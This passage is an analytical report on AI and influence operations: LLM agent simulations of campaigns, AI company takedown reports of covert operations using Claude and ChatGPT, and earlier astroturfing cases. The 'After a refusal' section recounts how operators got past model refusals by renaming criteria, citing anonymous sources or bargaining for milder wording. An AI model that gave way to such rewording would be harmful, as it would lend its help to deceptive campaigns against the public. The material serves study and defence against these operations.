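| r | The weight for repetition, which is 1 for a post the civilian hasn't seen before | 1 |
| λ | The update rate, or how easily this attitude changes | 0.2 |
| d | Which way the post pushes the attitude | 1 |
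| γ | How confident the judge is in its reading of the post | 0.8 |

With these values, one exposure moves the civilian by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.048 points. Seven different posts with the same ratings move the civilian by 0.336 points, exactly the lift in the public institutions runs. (That campaign wanted to lower trust, so d would be −1 and the 0.336 would be a fall.)

A post has less effect when a civilian sees it again. The repetition weight is r = max(ρ_min, ρⁿ), where n is the number of times the civilian has already seen the post, ρ is a decay factor and ρ_min is a floor. If ρ is 0.5 and there is no floor, the second viewing counts half as much as the first and the third a quarter as much. Seeing one post seven times then moves the civilian by about 0.095 points, compared with 0.336 for seven different posts.

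If the researchers had set the update rate at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same seven posts would move the civilian by 0.672 points, even though the operators hadn't written better posts or reached more people. At a rate of 0.1, the effect would be 0.168. If civilians didn't trust the source at all, no number of posts would move them. In a full run the relationship is less exact, because some civilians reach the end of the scale and because a civilian's attitudes can influence what they post. But the size of the lift still depends heavily on numbers chosen before the campaign began.

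The seven-post example is also simpler than the actual runs. In the public institutions design, the system processed about 597,000 exposures, or about 60 per civilian, so either the average exposure had a much smaller effect than 0.048 points, or exposures in opposite directions cancelled out, or both. Different combinations of weights, exposures and ratings could have produced the same 0.336, so we can't tell from the lift alone what made the campaign work.

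Olejnik and colleagues describe the lifts as results under declared assumptions, not as estimates of real persuasion. One advantage of their formula is that critics can see its assumptions and change them. The formula also reflects some findings from persuasion research, such as the importance of trust in the source. But researchers would need experiments on people to replace the example's values with realistic ones. The UK chatbot experiments measured the effects of whole conversations, not the effect of a sixth post from a stranger the reader only partly trusts.

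The operators also didn't have to find a grievance, because the researchers chose the three target attitudes, and the direction to move each one, in advance. The operators studied the population before they posted, but only to work out how to move it towards those targets. In the bus town, this would be like telling the operators to blame the council for late buses and leaving the rest to them. IO Factory therefore covers framing, planning and carrying out a campaign, but not finding the grievance, which is the step that would make the movement's design the model's own.

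### Populations that drift

Researchers can also have the simulated residents read the messages and write their updated opinions, instead of calculating those opinions with a formula. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) did this with networks of 30 agents. Each agent had a persona, with details such as an age, a job and a writing style, and rewrote its opinion every round after reading other agents' posts. Two campaign agents with equal budgets argued, one for a claim and one against it. A separate model scored the written opinions after the run, so the scoring couldn't influence the agents.

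This removes the update rate but introduces the model's own tendencies. In a pilot, Nasim and Fay let the agents choose their opening opinions, and every agent chose exactly zero, halfway between rejecting and accepting the claim. The researchers had to assign starting attitudes to get any disagreement. Simulated residents seem to have few complaints that a researcher hasn't given them, whereas residents of a real town already have complaints before any campaign arrives.

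Opinions also drifted when there was no campaign. On some claims, this drift made up a sizeable part of the change that a researcher without a matched baseline, like the one in IO Factory, would have credited to the campaign. Populations left alone also became more uniform over time. Nasim and Fay cite an earlier comparison with human discussions, which found that groups of role-playing models converge too much.

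Even with the drift subtracted, opinions tended to move towards the better-supported side of a claim, whichever side the campaigner was on. The campaign agents also didn't always argue their assigned position, especially when it conflicted with established evidence. A campaign can therefore fail in a simulation because its own agent argued for the other side. It is hard to say how this would carry over to a local grievance. A model's training data includes a great deal about vaccines, for example, but probably nothing about the 19:40 bus, so the model may have no strong leaning for the campaign to work with or against.

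Small details of the set-up can matter even more than the choice of topic. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate with the other or exploit it. They told each agent to play strategically for the highest payoff. When they rewrote these instructions from a paragraph into bullet points with the same meaning, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The same change moved the cooperation rate of DeepSeek-V3.2 agents by about 1 point.

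Other changes, such as how the agents' memories were presented, had little effect. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which details matter without testing them, and need to test several models. Two of these researchers, Jinyi Ye and Emilio Ferrara, also worked on the study of ten operators, which used one model and one hashtag. IO Factory's reported results also come from a single model, although Olejnik and colleagues did preliminary runs with others.

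### Testing defences

Simulations are more useful for studying a campaign than for studying its audience. Researchers create the fake accounts in a simulation, so they can count how many a detector misses. They can't do this on a real platform because nobody has a complete list of the fake accounts there. *TeleTwin* (2026) presents a simulation of Telegram crisis discussions, calibrated to real ones, for testing methods that look for coordinated channels. It also cites an earlier simulation, BotSim, in which detectors trained on older kinds of bots were less accurate against accounts run by a language model.

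IO Factory also keeps a record that no investigator of a real campaign would have. A researcher can trace a change in one civilian's attitude back through the formula and the judge's ratings to the post that caused it. In the real town, the care worker may not know which of the posts she read in February made her angry at the council. Researchers could run the same campaign with and without a defence, such as warning labels or a counter-campaign, and use these records to see where the defence took effect. Olejnik and colleagues list this as future work.

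A defence that does well in a simulation may still do badly outside it. The ten operators' posts were far more alike than those of ordinary users, so a detector trained on them might detect a pattern in Llama 3.3's writing instead of a sign of coordination. But if a defence fails against a simulated swarm, its designers can learn of at least one weakness before anyone exploits it.

### Simulated voters and real ones

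Turnout is one of the few outcomes for which researchers can compare a simulated campaign with a large real experiment. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 61 million users a message about voting. The version that showed which friends had already voted raised verified turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, while a plain reminder had no detectable effect. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) repeated the experiment with 20,000 agents, using US census demographics and a network of real Twitter connections.

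In Shirani and Bayati's simulation, as in the real experiment, messages about other users' voting plans raised turnout more than plain reminders did, and some agents who had received no message were influenced by friends who had. The sizes of the effects differed from those in the real experiment, which Shirani and Bayati think is probably because the agents' social lives were shallow, with no offline contact or everyday distractions.

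Even the matching pattern is weak evidence, because the Facebook study is famous and was very likely described in the models' training data. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, warn that simulated agents may reproduce events from their training data instead of generating the behaviour afresh. Their review of the field found that in many studies, researchers judged their simulations only by whether the results seemed believable. They add that different mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern, so a simulation can match reality without reproducing its causes.

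Nobody has yet organised around a latent grievance, so there is no earlier experiment to compare a simulation with. A simulation of the bus campaign might predict that sixty residents would come to the March meeting, but each simulated resident would attend because a model had generated that decision. The real care worker would also have to finish her shift, find childcare and, unless she has a car, catch one of the late buses.

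## Takedown reports: what operators have used models for

The campaigners in the simulations worked for researchers and had no stake in the outcome. AI companies sometimes find real campaigners among their users, and the companies' takedown reports show what people with political aims ask a model to do.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and several surveillance projects. OpenAI's recent cases come from three of its reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the ratings for the October cases.

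For each case, the table shows who chose the issue, who planned the campaign, what the model did and how far the campaign spread on the Breakout Scale. The companies don't always say who planned the campaign. Where they describe no planning by the model, the table lists the operators as the planners.

| Campaign | Who chose the issue | Who planned it | What the model did | Breakout category | Source |
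|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya: praise for the government on electricity prices | The operator | The operator | Wrote and polished batches of 50 posts | 1 | Anthropic |
| US: data centres and electricity prices | Operators in China | The operators | Wrote comments, made images, edited work reports | 1 | OpenAI |
| Malaysia: election platform for sale | A Turkish company | The company, using software that Claude built | Built the voter-targeting system, rewrote news, wrote false dossiers | 2 | Anthropic |
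| Six continents: about 70 fake news sites | A French advertising agency or its clients | The agency | Wrote and rewrote articles in about 20 languages | 2 | Anthropic |
| Iran: exiled opposition group | People aligned with the group | The same people, with a committee's approval | Posed as a real activist, profiled Iranians, wrote posts | 2 | Anthropic |
| Iran: three state propaganda institutions | The institutions | Their staff, with plans that Claude drafted | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and posts | 3 | Anthropic |
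| Bangladesh: support for the ousted Awami League | One operator | The operator | Invented headlines and news stories | 3 | Anthropic |
| UAE: Muslim Brotherhood and Sudan | The operator, for government officials | The operator | Wrote briefings, UN testimony and files on politicians | 3 | Anthropic |
| Russia's Rybar network | The operators | The operators, with proposals that ChatGPT edited | Wrote posts, translated sales material | 3 (top end) | OpenAI |
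| Central African Republic: pro-Russian radio | The operator | The operator, mostly beforehand | Wrote scripts, contracts and posts | 4 | Anthropic |
| Argentina: defence of an alleged cult leader | The operators | The operators | Wrote articles and comments | 4 (low end) | OpenAI |
| Sub-Saharan Africa: articles by an invented expert | The user and a manager | The user and a manager | Wrote articles and posts | 4 (low end) | OpenAI |
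| Iranian fake journalists | The operators or a client | The operators | Polished articles, wrote pitches and comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Bot Mutiny |
| Latin America: Russian front think tank | The operators | The operators | Mostly wrote reports to a superior | 5 | Bot Mutiny |
| Japan: attacks on Sanae Takaichi | The operator | The operator, after ChatGPT refused to help | Edited a status report | Not rated | OpenAI |
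| Russian state media | Newsroom staff | No single campaign | Translated and rewrote stories | Not rated | Anthropic |
| Persian Gulf: S2T surveillance platform | The company | No campaign observed | Sorted social media posts by group, place and politics | Not rated | Anthropic |

The companies do not describe a model choosing the issue in any of these cases. The operators already served a government, a party or a client, and most of them knew what they wanted to say.

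Takedown reports would rarely include a movement that a model had designed from scratch, because the companies that publish them look for deception. Someone who asks a model what a town's residents are unhappy about looks like a journalist or a councillor, and an organiser who then campaigned under her own name would not be running a covert operation. The absence of such movements from the reports is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried to design one.

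### Writers and office staff

In the Kenyan case, one operator had Claude turn topics, talking points and hashtags into sets of 50 posts that read like spontaneous comments. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. The operator also used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic concludes that the operator had decided on the core messages before using Claude, and that Claude mainly increased the number of posts and made them seem authentic.

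Many Kenyans presumably share a complaint about expensive electricity. The campaign told people that the government had already dealt with the problem, rather than organising them around it. According to Anthropic, the posts reached no real people outside a circle of fake accounts and local influencers.

In the Central African Republic, the operator had also done most of the planning beforehand, but used Claude to run an organisation as well as to write for it. Claude drafted employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It wrote job descriptions and a scheme for scoring journalists' articles, and recommended whom to keep and dismiss. Resource mobilisation theory suggests that organisers need this kind of help most.

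The operation was rated Category Four largely because Radio Lengo Songo broadcast its material. Anthropic cites an investigation by the project All Eyes on Wagner, which found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017. The operation used Claude to help fill airtime on a station that already had a transmitter and listeners.

### Sorting a population

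Two companies used Claude to read whole populations, which is closer to the first of the five steps.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. It used Claude to build a system that combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It then looked for places where messages about race, religion and royalty might work. These divisions were already well known in Malaysian politics, so the profiles helped the company choose where to exploit them but didn't uncover a grievance that nobody had organised around.

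The other company appears to be S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which open-source research describes as an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. Its operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. For each, Claude returned the writer's likely location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating. The platform then produced briefings in formal Arabic on the mood of each Gulf nationality, with recommended counternarratives.

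A system like this could in principle detect that rural families and young people were complaining about the same thing. Anthropic doesn't report how accurate the sorting was, and the measurement studies give reason to distrust such labels when the group is small. The briefings also offered counternarratives, which are meant to weaken a complaint rather than build a movement around it, and the likely customers were governments that would want to hear about discontent early so they could contain it. Anthropic banned the account while the platform was still a pilot, and found no evidence that S2T had moved on to infiltrating or hacking anyone.

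Surveillance units seem to have gained a lot from this sort of reading. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious affairs unit in which a single office, using an AI assistant, now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that once needed many teams of analysts.

An operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria went beyond profiling people and tried to recruit informants. The operator, whom Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, had Claude turn conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles identifying people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause. Over several days, the operator, who spoke no Arabic, then tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units, offering to pay for information. Claude drafted the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in.

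In this case, a model helped to find people's troubles, draft an approach and carry on the conversation. But the operator wanted each recruit to have a private reason to cooperate and to keep quiet about it, whereas members of a movement have to know that they share a problem.

### Complaints that belonged to someone else

The operators of the campaign about data centres used a grievance that Americans were already voicing. Posing as Americans, they said in comments and cartoons that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they probably worked in the social media team of a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

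One set of cartoons was about a grid operator's capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The posts blamed data centres for the rising price of this capacity and argued that ordinary families paid for it. They linked to real news stories, and the campaign's operators took some of their material from a legitimate regional newspaper. The complaint, the explanation and much of the evidence therefore existed before the campaign, and the operators added false identities and some drawings.

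OpenAI put the operation in Category One. It found no evidence that the operation had spread beyond its own activity, and most posts drew little or no visible reaction.

OpenAI has an interest in this subject. It needs data centres, which its report calls a foundation of American technological leadership, and the second operation in the report included accounts that probably belonged to a network spreading false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. At a public event, OpenAI's investigators said that they pursue deception and hidden coordination, not legitimate debate. The low rating supports them to some extent, because a company determined to discredit its critics would have had little reason to stress that the fake ones had almost no audience.

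Still, OpenAI devoted a report to operations with so little reach, and the subject may have influenced that choice. A reader who remembered only that China had campaigned against data centres might conclude that the opposition to them was Chinese, which the evidence doesn't support. Residents in the bus town would face the same problem if a newspaper exposed the rival coach firm, because the council could then dismiss sixty genuine passengers as acting for the firm.

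In October 2025 the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. In response, someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit her, and listed six lines of attack. Only the last was about Inner Mongolia, and it involved spreading positive comments about conditions there. The others included the cost of living, Takaichi's position on immigration, anger about US tariffs and an accusation that she had far-right leanings.

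ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered five of the six topics. It left out Inner Mongolia, the complaint that had started the campaign, and replaced it with complaints that might appeal to people in Japan. A person had chosen those complaints before asking the model for anything.

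OpenAI found little engagement with the campaign. No video it found on the operation's YouTube channel had more than four views, the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108, and the posts on X typically got no reactions. The main hashtag, which means "right-wing symbiont", was unidiomatic Japanese at first, and accounts later switched to a more natural version. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, since the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. Even so, basing the campaign on real and widespread complaints was not enough to give it an audience.

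Operators can also co-opt an existing movement. One network that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group in exile, changed the slogan of Iran's 2022 protests from "Woman, Life, Freedom" to "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". Its first Instagram posts avoided naming the group. The network also had a Claude-based agent pose as a real activist and discuss politics with his contacts inside Iran, who apparently didn't know it wasn't him. Unlike the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, this agent posed as someone its targets knew, but Anthropic doesn't report whether that made it more persuasive.

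### Plans on paper

The three Iranian institutions come closest to having a model plan their campaigns. One belongs to the culture ministry, one runs what it calls a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad, and the third is a state cultural observatory. They had Claude write operating manuals, databases of people to target, schedules for promoting content, and a nine-part portfolio for influencing opinion abroad. Anthropic judges that this work would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office.

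That is substantial uplift in planning, but it doesn't show that the plans were good. The institutions took their aims from a state doctrine of "explanatory jihad", which makes producing propaganda a religious duty, so Claude didn't have to work out what the audience cared about. It also didn't have to find an audience from nothing, because the Mashhad group paid to promote its content on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, some of which have ties to the Revolutionary Guards.

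One of the documents was a complete organisational plan for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader, the clearest example in these cases of a model planning a mass gathering. But a state funeral can draw on officials, public broadcasters and existing supporters, which the bus passengers would not have.

A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and hold large events. Other prompts outlined options for a campaign in Madagascar, including inflaming protests there. The most expensive project would have cost up to $600,000 a year.

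These prompts concern protest more directly than anything else in the reports, but the user supplied the proposals and ChatGPT translated or edited them. OpenAI could not find any matching activity on the ground. Still, the budget shows that people who sell this work for a living expected to need local agents and a good deal of money, even with a language model to help with the writing.

### Staff who did not know their employer

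The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 recruited real people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. Its front, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled the center through an invented person called Mia Clark.

Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's view that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". Much of what the centre published seems to have been their own good-faith research rather than text from a model.

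The researchers took real, continuing action under a hidden organiser, but they did it as a job, with work to do and someone to report to. OpenAI doesn't describe them as sharing a grievance or pursuing a political goal of their own, so they would have no obvious reason to carry on if Mia Clark stopped writing to them.

The operators also claimed a success in Peru. They said that in May 2026 they sent schools an email that appeared to come from Lima's regional education authority. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader during the Second World War. Many Poles revile Bandera because his movement killed Poles and Jews.

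According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet then reported that one such event had taken place, a Polish site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who profess support for Bandera.

The school appears to have obeyed what looked like an official instruction, which doesn't require a grievance, while the reaction in Poland drew on an old and genuine one. The operators exploited that anger from the other side of the world, but it was hardly latent, and they didn't create a group to act on it.

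OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, its highest rating so far. It could arguably be Category Six, since a politician's call for a ban can qualify. The choice may depend on how much of the politician's reaction one attributes to the hoax.

ChatGPT played a small part in this. The operators mostly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. They did use it for some forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russian staff wanted a shortcut for their office work, and that the shortcut helped get them caught.

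The operators' reports to their superior gave OpenAI an unusually full view of the operation, but they were unreliable because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore had to look elsewhere for evidence of each claim.

Anthropic's case from the United Arab Emirates has a similar uncertainty. The operator, whom Anthropic links to government officials there, had Claude write testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. In its summary of trends, Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the council, but in its account of the case itself, it says it can't confirm whether any of the testimony reached its audience.

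### After a refusal

The models refused some requests in these operations, usually the most flagrant ones. In the Central African Republic operation, Claude refused to name real people as militants in material meant to make the security forces target them. It also declined to help the operator in Syria with covert interrogation or creating fake personas on a large scale. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li.

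When Claude refused or objected, the operators usually changed their approach and continued. The operator in the Central African Republic attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected that the scheme for scoring journalists was politically weighted, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores. In Malaysia, Claude recognised a dossier as material for political defamation, and the operator bargained for milder wording. In the Japanese case, the refusal seems to have delayed the operator by at most about two weeks.

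The published cases overrepresent persistent operators, because an operator who gives up at the first refusal leaves no campaign for a company to expose. The cases therefore can't show that refusals are ineffective. The reports also omit how many requests the models received in each operation, which makes it impossible to calculate a refusal rate.

The models generally refused requests that were objectionable on their face, such as defaming a named person, but still helped with ordinary office work, which is most of what an organiser needs. A plan for packing the March meeting would not look alarming, whether a passenger or the coach firm asked for it. ChatGPT refused the plan against Takaichi, but that user had openly described using fake accounts to discredit a politician.

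### Why most of them reached so few people

An example from the Rybar case helps distinguish the effect of a text from the effect of the account that posts it. A user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

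OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets. That seems right, although followers may not explain everything. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers, but its tweet had about 2,600 times as many views. The wording, X's ranking software or luck might account for the rest.

Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations for OpenAI, had made much the same point two years earlier. He told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators produce more and translate better, but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting the content to people in a credible way.

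Some operators reached an audience by getting into established media. An Iranian operation's fake journalists placed almost 100 articles under seven names between July 2025 and October 2026, and one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. The same operation's social media comments attracted little attention. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations and finds that those that place material in real media generally reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

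The ratings aren't independent evidence for that pattern, because an operation can reach Category Four just by appearing in mainstream media, whatever the size of its audience. The campaign for the alleged cult leader in Argentina reached the low end of Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles, though its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers. Rybar's operation stayed in Category Three despite the tweet with 150,000 views. The pattern may well be real, but confirming it would require counting readers.

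The Iranian articles are also the best evidence that a model can help with distribution. Linvill told NPR that AI gave the operators English that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to produce a few years ago. The articles could then reach the audience those outlets already had. The bus passengers could do the same openly by sending a well-written letter to the local paper.

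Low reach may also mean that a company stopped the operation in time. Anthropic says it disrupted several campaigns before they could build an audience. This is plausible for Malaysia, where the domain for the platform's fake news site was registered in May 2026 and Anthropic had acted by the end of August. It is less convincing for the French agency. Most of that network's commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025, and Anthropic's disruptions began in December, so the network had at least four months to build an audience. It published at least 8,913 articles, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

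In the Japanese case, the AI company didn't stop the campaign. Social media platforms removed many of its accounts, which must have hurt it, but the wider Chinese effort had little more success. According to the same user, one unit made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. Operators have reason to exaggerate their engagement, so the true share is probably no higher.

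Other figures from operators are much less reliable. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for a senior official's account, but the platform also offered to generate artificial views, and the operator asked for a million of them for the prime minister. The dashboard figures therefore measure the software's activity rather than how many Malaysians watched.

### What each company misses

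Operators use models from more than one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that an operation Anthropic exposed that year was linked to the same actor as one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign through a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. The operator in Bangladesh had Claude write image prompts and probably used them with another company's model, since Claude couldn't produce images.

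Some of the larger operations may be almost invisible to both companies. According to the user in the Japanese case, Chinese teams were running models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, where no outside company could see or refuse the requests. OpenAI learned about this only because that user edited the paperwork with ChatGPT.

Social media companies hold different evidence from AI companies. A lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate the articles by Dr Manuel Godsin, the invented expert whose doctorate nobody could trace. Meta could see who was running the Facebook pages that posted the operation's content, and banned them. OpenAI could see the user's drafts and a manager's instructions in Russian, so the two companies learned more together than either would have alone.

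Even with both sets of evidence, investigators may not recognise that two cases are related. Anthropic links the operator in the Central African Republic to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI also found signs connecting Politology to the fake think tank in Latin America, though it didn't attribute the operation to a specific actor. If both links are correct, one organisation was running a radio station's output through Claude and using ChatGPT to write to its superiors.

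The influence operations Anthropic reported all used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used the more capable Fable or Mythos classes. A stronger model might plan better or run more of a campaign by itself. It would still have needed a way to reach an audience, such as the radio station in Bangui or the account with 600,000 followers, unless it could find a grievance that people would spread on their own.

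## Field evidence: hidden organisers and real people

Journalists, prosecutors and academics usually come across a campaign after it has reached the public through rallies, comments sent to a regulator or online posts. Two of their best records date from before AI could write convincingly.

### Rallies called from St Petersburg

The Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg organisation behind Russia's 2016 social media campaign, posed as American activists and created 129 Facebook events between 2015 and 2017. Facebook told the US Senate in a written answer that about 338,300 accounts had viewed the events (quoted in Bangor Daily News, 2018). Some 62,500 accounts were marked as going and another 25,800 as interested.

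That is an average of about 480 sign-ups per event, but clicking "going" doesn't commit anyone to attend, and Facebook had no data on whether the events took place. CNN (2018) found that real Americans took to the streets on several occasions. Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference describes some rallies that drew few people, if any, and others that drew hundreds. The Senate Intelligence Committee also concluded that the campaign had provoked real-world events.

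Besides using event pages, the agency's staff messaged Facebook users personally and asked them to attend the events, according to Newsy's summary of Mueller's findings. A model could now hold conversations like these with many more people at once.

The staff did not have to find a latent grievance, however, because their fake accounts claimed to be aligned with groups such as the Tea Party and Black Lives Matter, which had already given people a cause, slogans and experience of protest. The rallies show that a hidden organiser abroad can get real people to act once, on a complaint that others have organised around. The sign-up figures can't show whether anyone came back.

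### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster access. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the repeal. An investigation by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

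About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a $4.2 million campaign funded by the broadband industry. The industry seems to have planned to recruit real people. It hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers, and these offered gift cards and sweepstakes entries to people who joined the campaign. But nearly all of the lead generators made up the responses, according to the investigators' report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021). Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* adds that the investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though they had ignored warning signs. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million.

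Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that fake comments came from both sides. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. With some software, one person produced nearly as many comments as an entire industry had paid for. A language model could make the fraud harder to spot by making each comment different, but producing large numbers was already easy years before ChatGPT.

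The contractors did badly at recruiting real people, the part of building a movement that matters most. Even with millions of dollars and prizes to hand out, they found it easier to invent supporters.

It is also unclear how much the comments achieved. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal, and the investigators concluded that many of the industry's comments had given the repeal "cover". That would have made the decision easier to defend without necessarily causing it.

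### What a null result can rule out

The Internet Research Agency was also active on Twitter, where researchers could study its audience. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users from April 2016 and just before that year's election. The researchers also knew how the respondents had voted, and collected the posts of every account each of them followed. They could therefore identify which Russian posts could have appeared on each person's screen, but not which ones the person read.

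They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts. But 10% of the respondents accounted for 98% of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median number of Russian posts was zero. Strong Republicans could have seen about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already leaned towards Donald Trump.

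Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their views more. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's positions on eight issues, how polarised they thought the candidates were, or how they voted.

A null result can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. To tell these apart, the researchers tested which effect sizes their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, that is 6 points, so a shift of 2 or 3 points is still possible.

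The best estimate for voting was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a plausible range from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, so an effect at the top of the range would not be trivial. But the range applies to Twitter users, who were only about a fifth of American adults.

The study didn't assign the posts at random, which limits what it can rule out. Committed Republicans had little room to move further towards Trump, and the same posts might have had more effect on undecided voters. The study also leaves out Facebook and the hacking of emails. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

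The most important gap for a study of movements is that a survey of this size can hardly detect rare actions. If each of the 62,500 accounts that marked "going" on Facebook had belonged to a different American adult, and all of those adults had turned up, they would have been about one in 3,900 American adults. A random sample of 1,496 adults would contain 0.4 such people on average, and about two in three samples would contain none. A foreign agency could therefore have brought tens of thousands of people onto the streets without this kind of survey detecting it.

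### Neighbours for the cameras

Flock Safety sells cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars and store the results for the police. In 2026 many American towns turned against them. *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (Axios, 2026) describes an investigation in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, which found that a police officer had used the system more than 40 times to track a former partner.

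That July, while Knox County, Tennessee, was debating its own cameras, Ashley Smith received a text message from Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group she had never heard of (Sledge, 2026, *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, The Intercept). The group asked her to speak up for the cameras and offered to have AI draft an email to officials. Smith noticed that she would get a draft only if she said she supported the cameras. She wrote her own email instead, attacking the campaign.

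The campaign was a partnership between Flock and the group, a new nonprofit. Neither answered The Intercept's requests for comment. On its website, the group said that Flock had contributed its experience with the technology, but that the group had "independently designed and managed" the campaign. It said the aim was to help residents share their experiences with decision-makers. Craig Aaron of Free Press, an advocacy organisation that opposes Flock, told Sledge that there were no neighbours or communities behind the campaign. In August the county commission voted to cancel the contract.

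Whether this was astroturfing depends partly on what a resident saw, because the website disclosed the partnership but the text message to Smith revealed little about who was behind it. Alloing and colleagues' distinction is useful here, since the sponsor was at best partly open, while any resident who sent an email could have been sincere.

The same group campaigned for a merger between the media companies Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. Rachel Antell, who opposes the merger, typed her objections into the group's website, and its AI tool produced a letter in favour. *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (Antell, 2026) includes a reply from the group's spokesman, Tanner Kelly. He said that thousands of real Californians had taken part and that Antell had knowingly submitted a contrary answer to an advocacy campaign to see what would happen, but that the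 result "should not have happened". He also said the group had strengthened its safeguards. When Antell returned to the site, the survey was closed.

In Cleveland, an unidentified sender calling himself Sam texted residents about licence plate readers in the name of a real organisation. The organisation had nobody by that name and threatened legal action. Signal Cleveland reports that the texts announced a council vote, but none was scheduled. Residents who clicked "support" had to describe how crime had affected them or someone they knew, and then received a tailored AI-written email to send to their council member.

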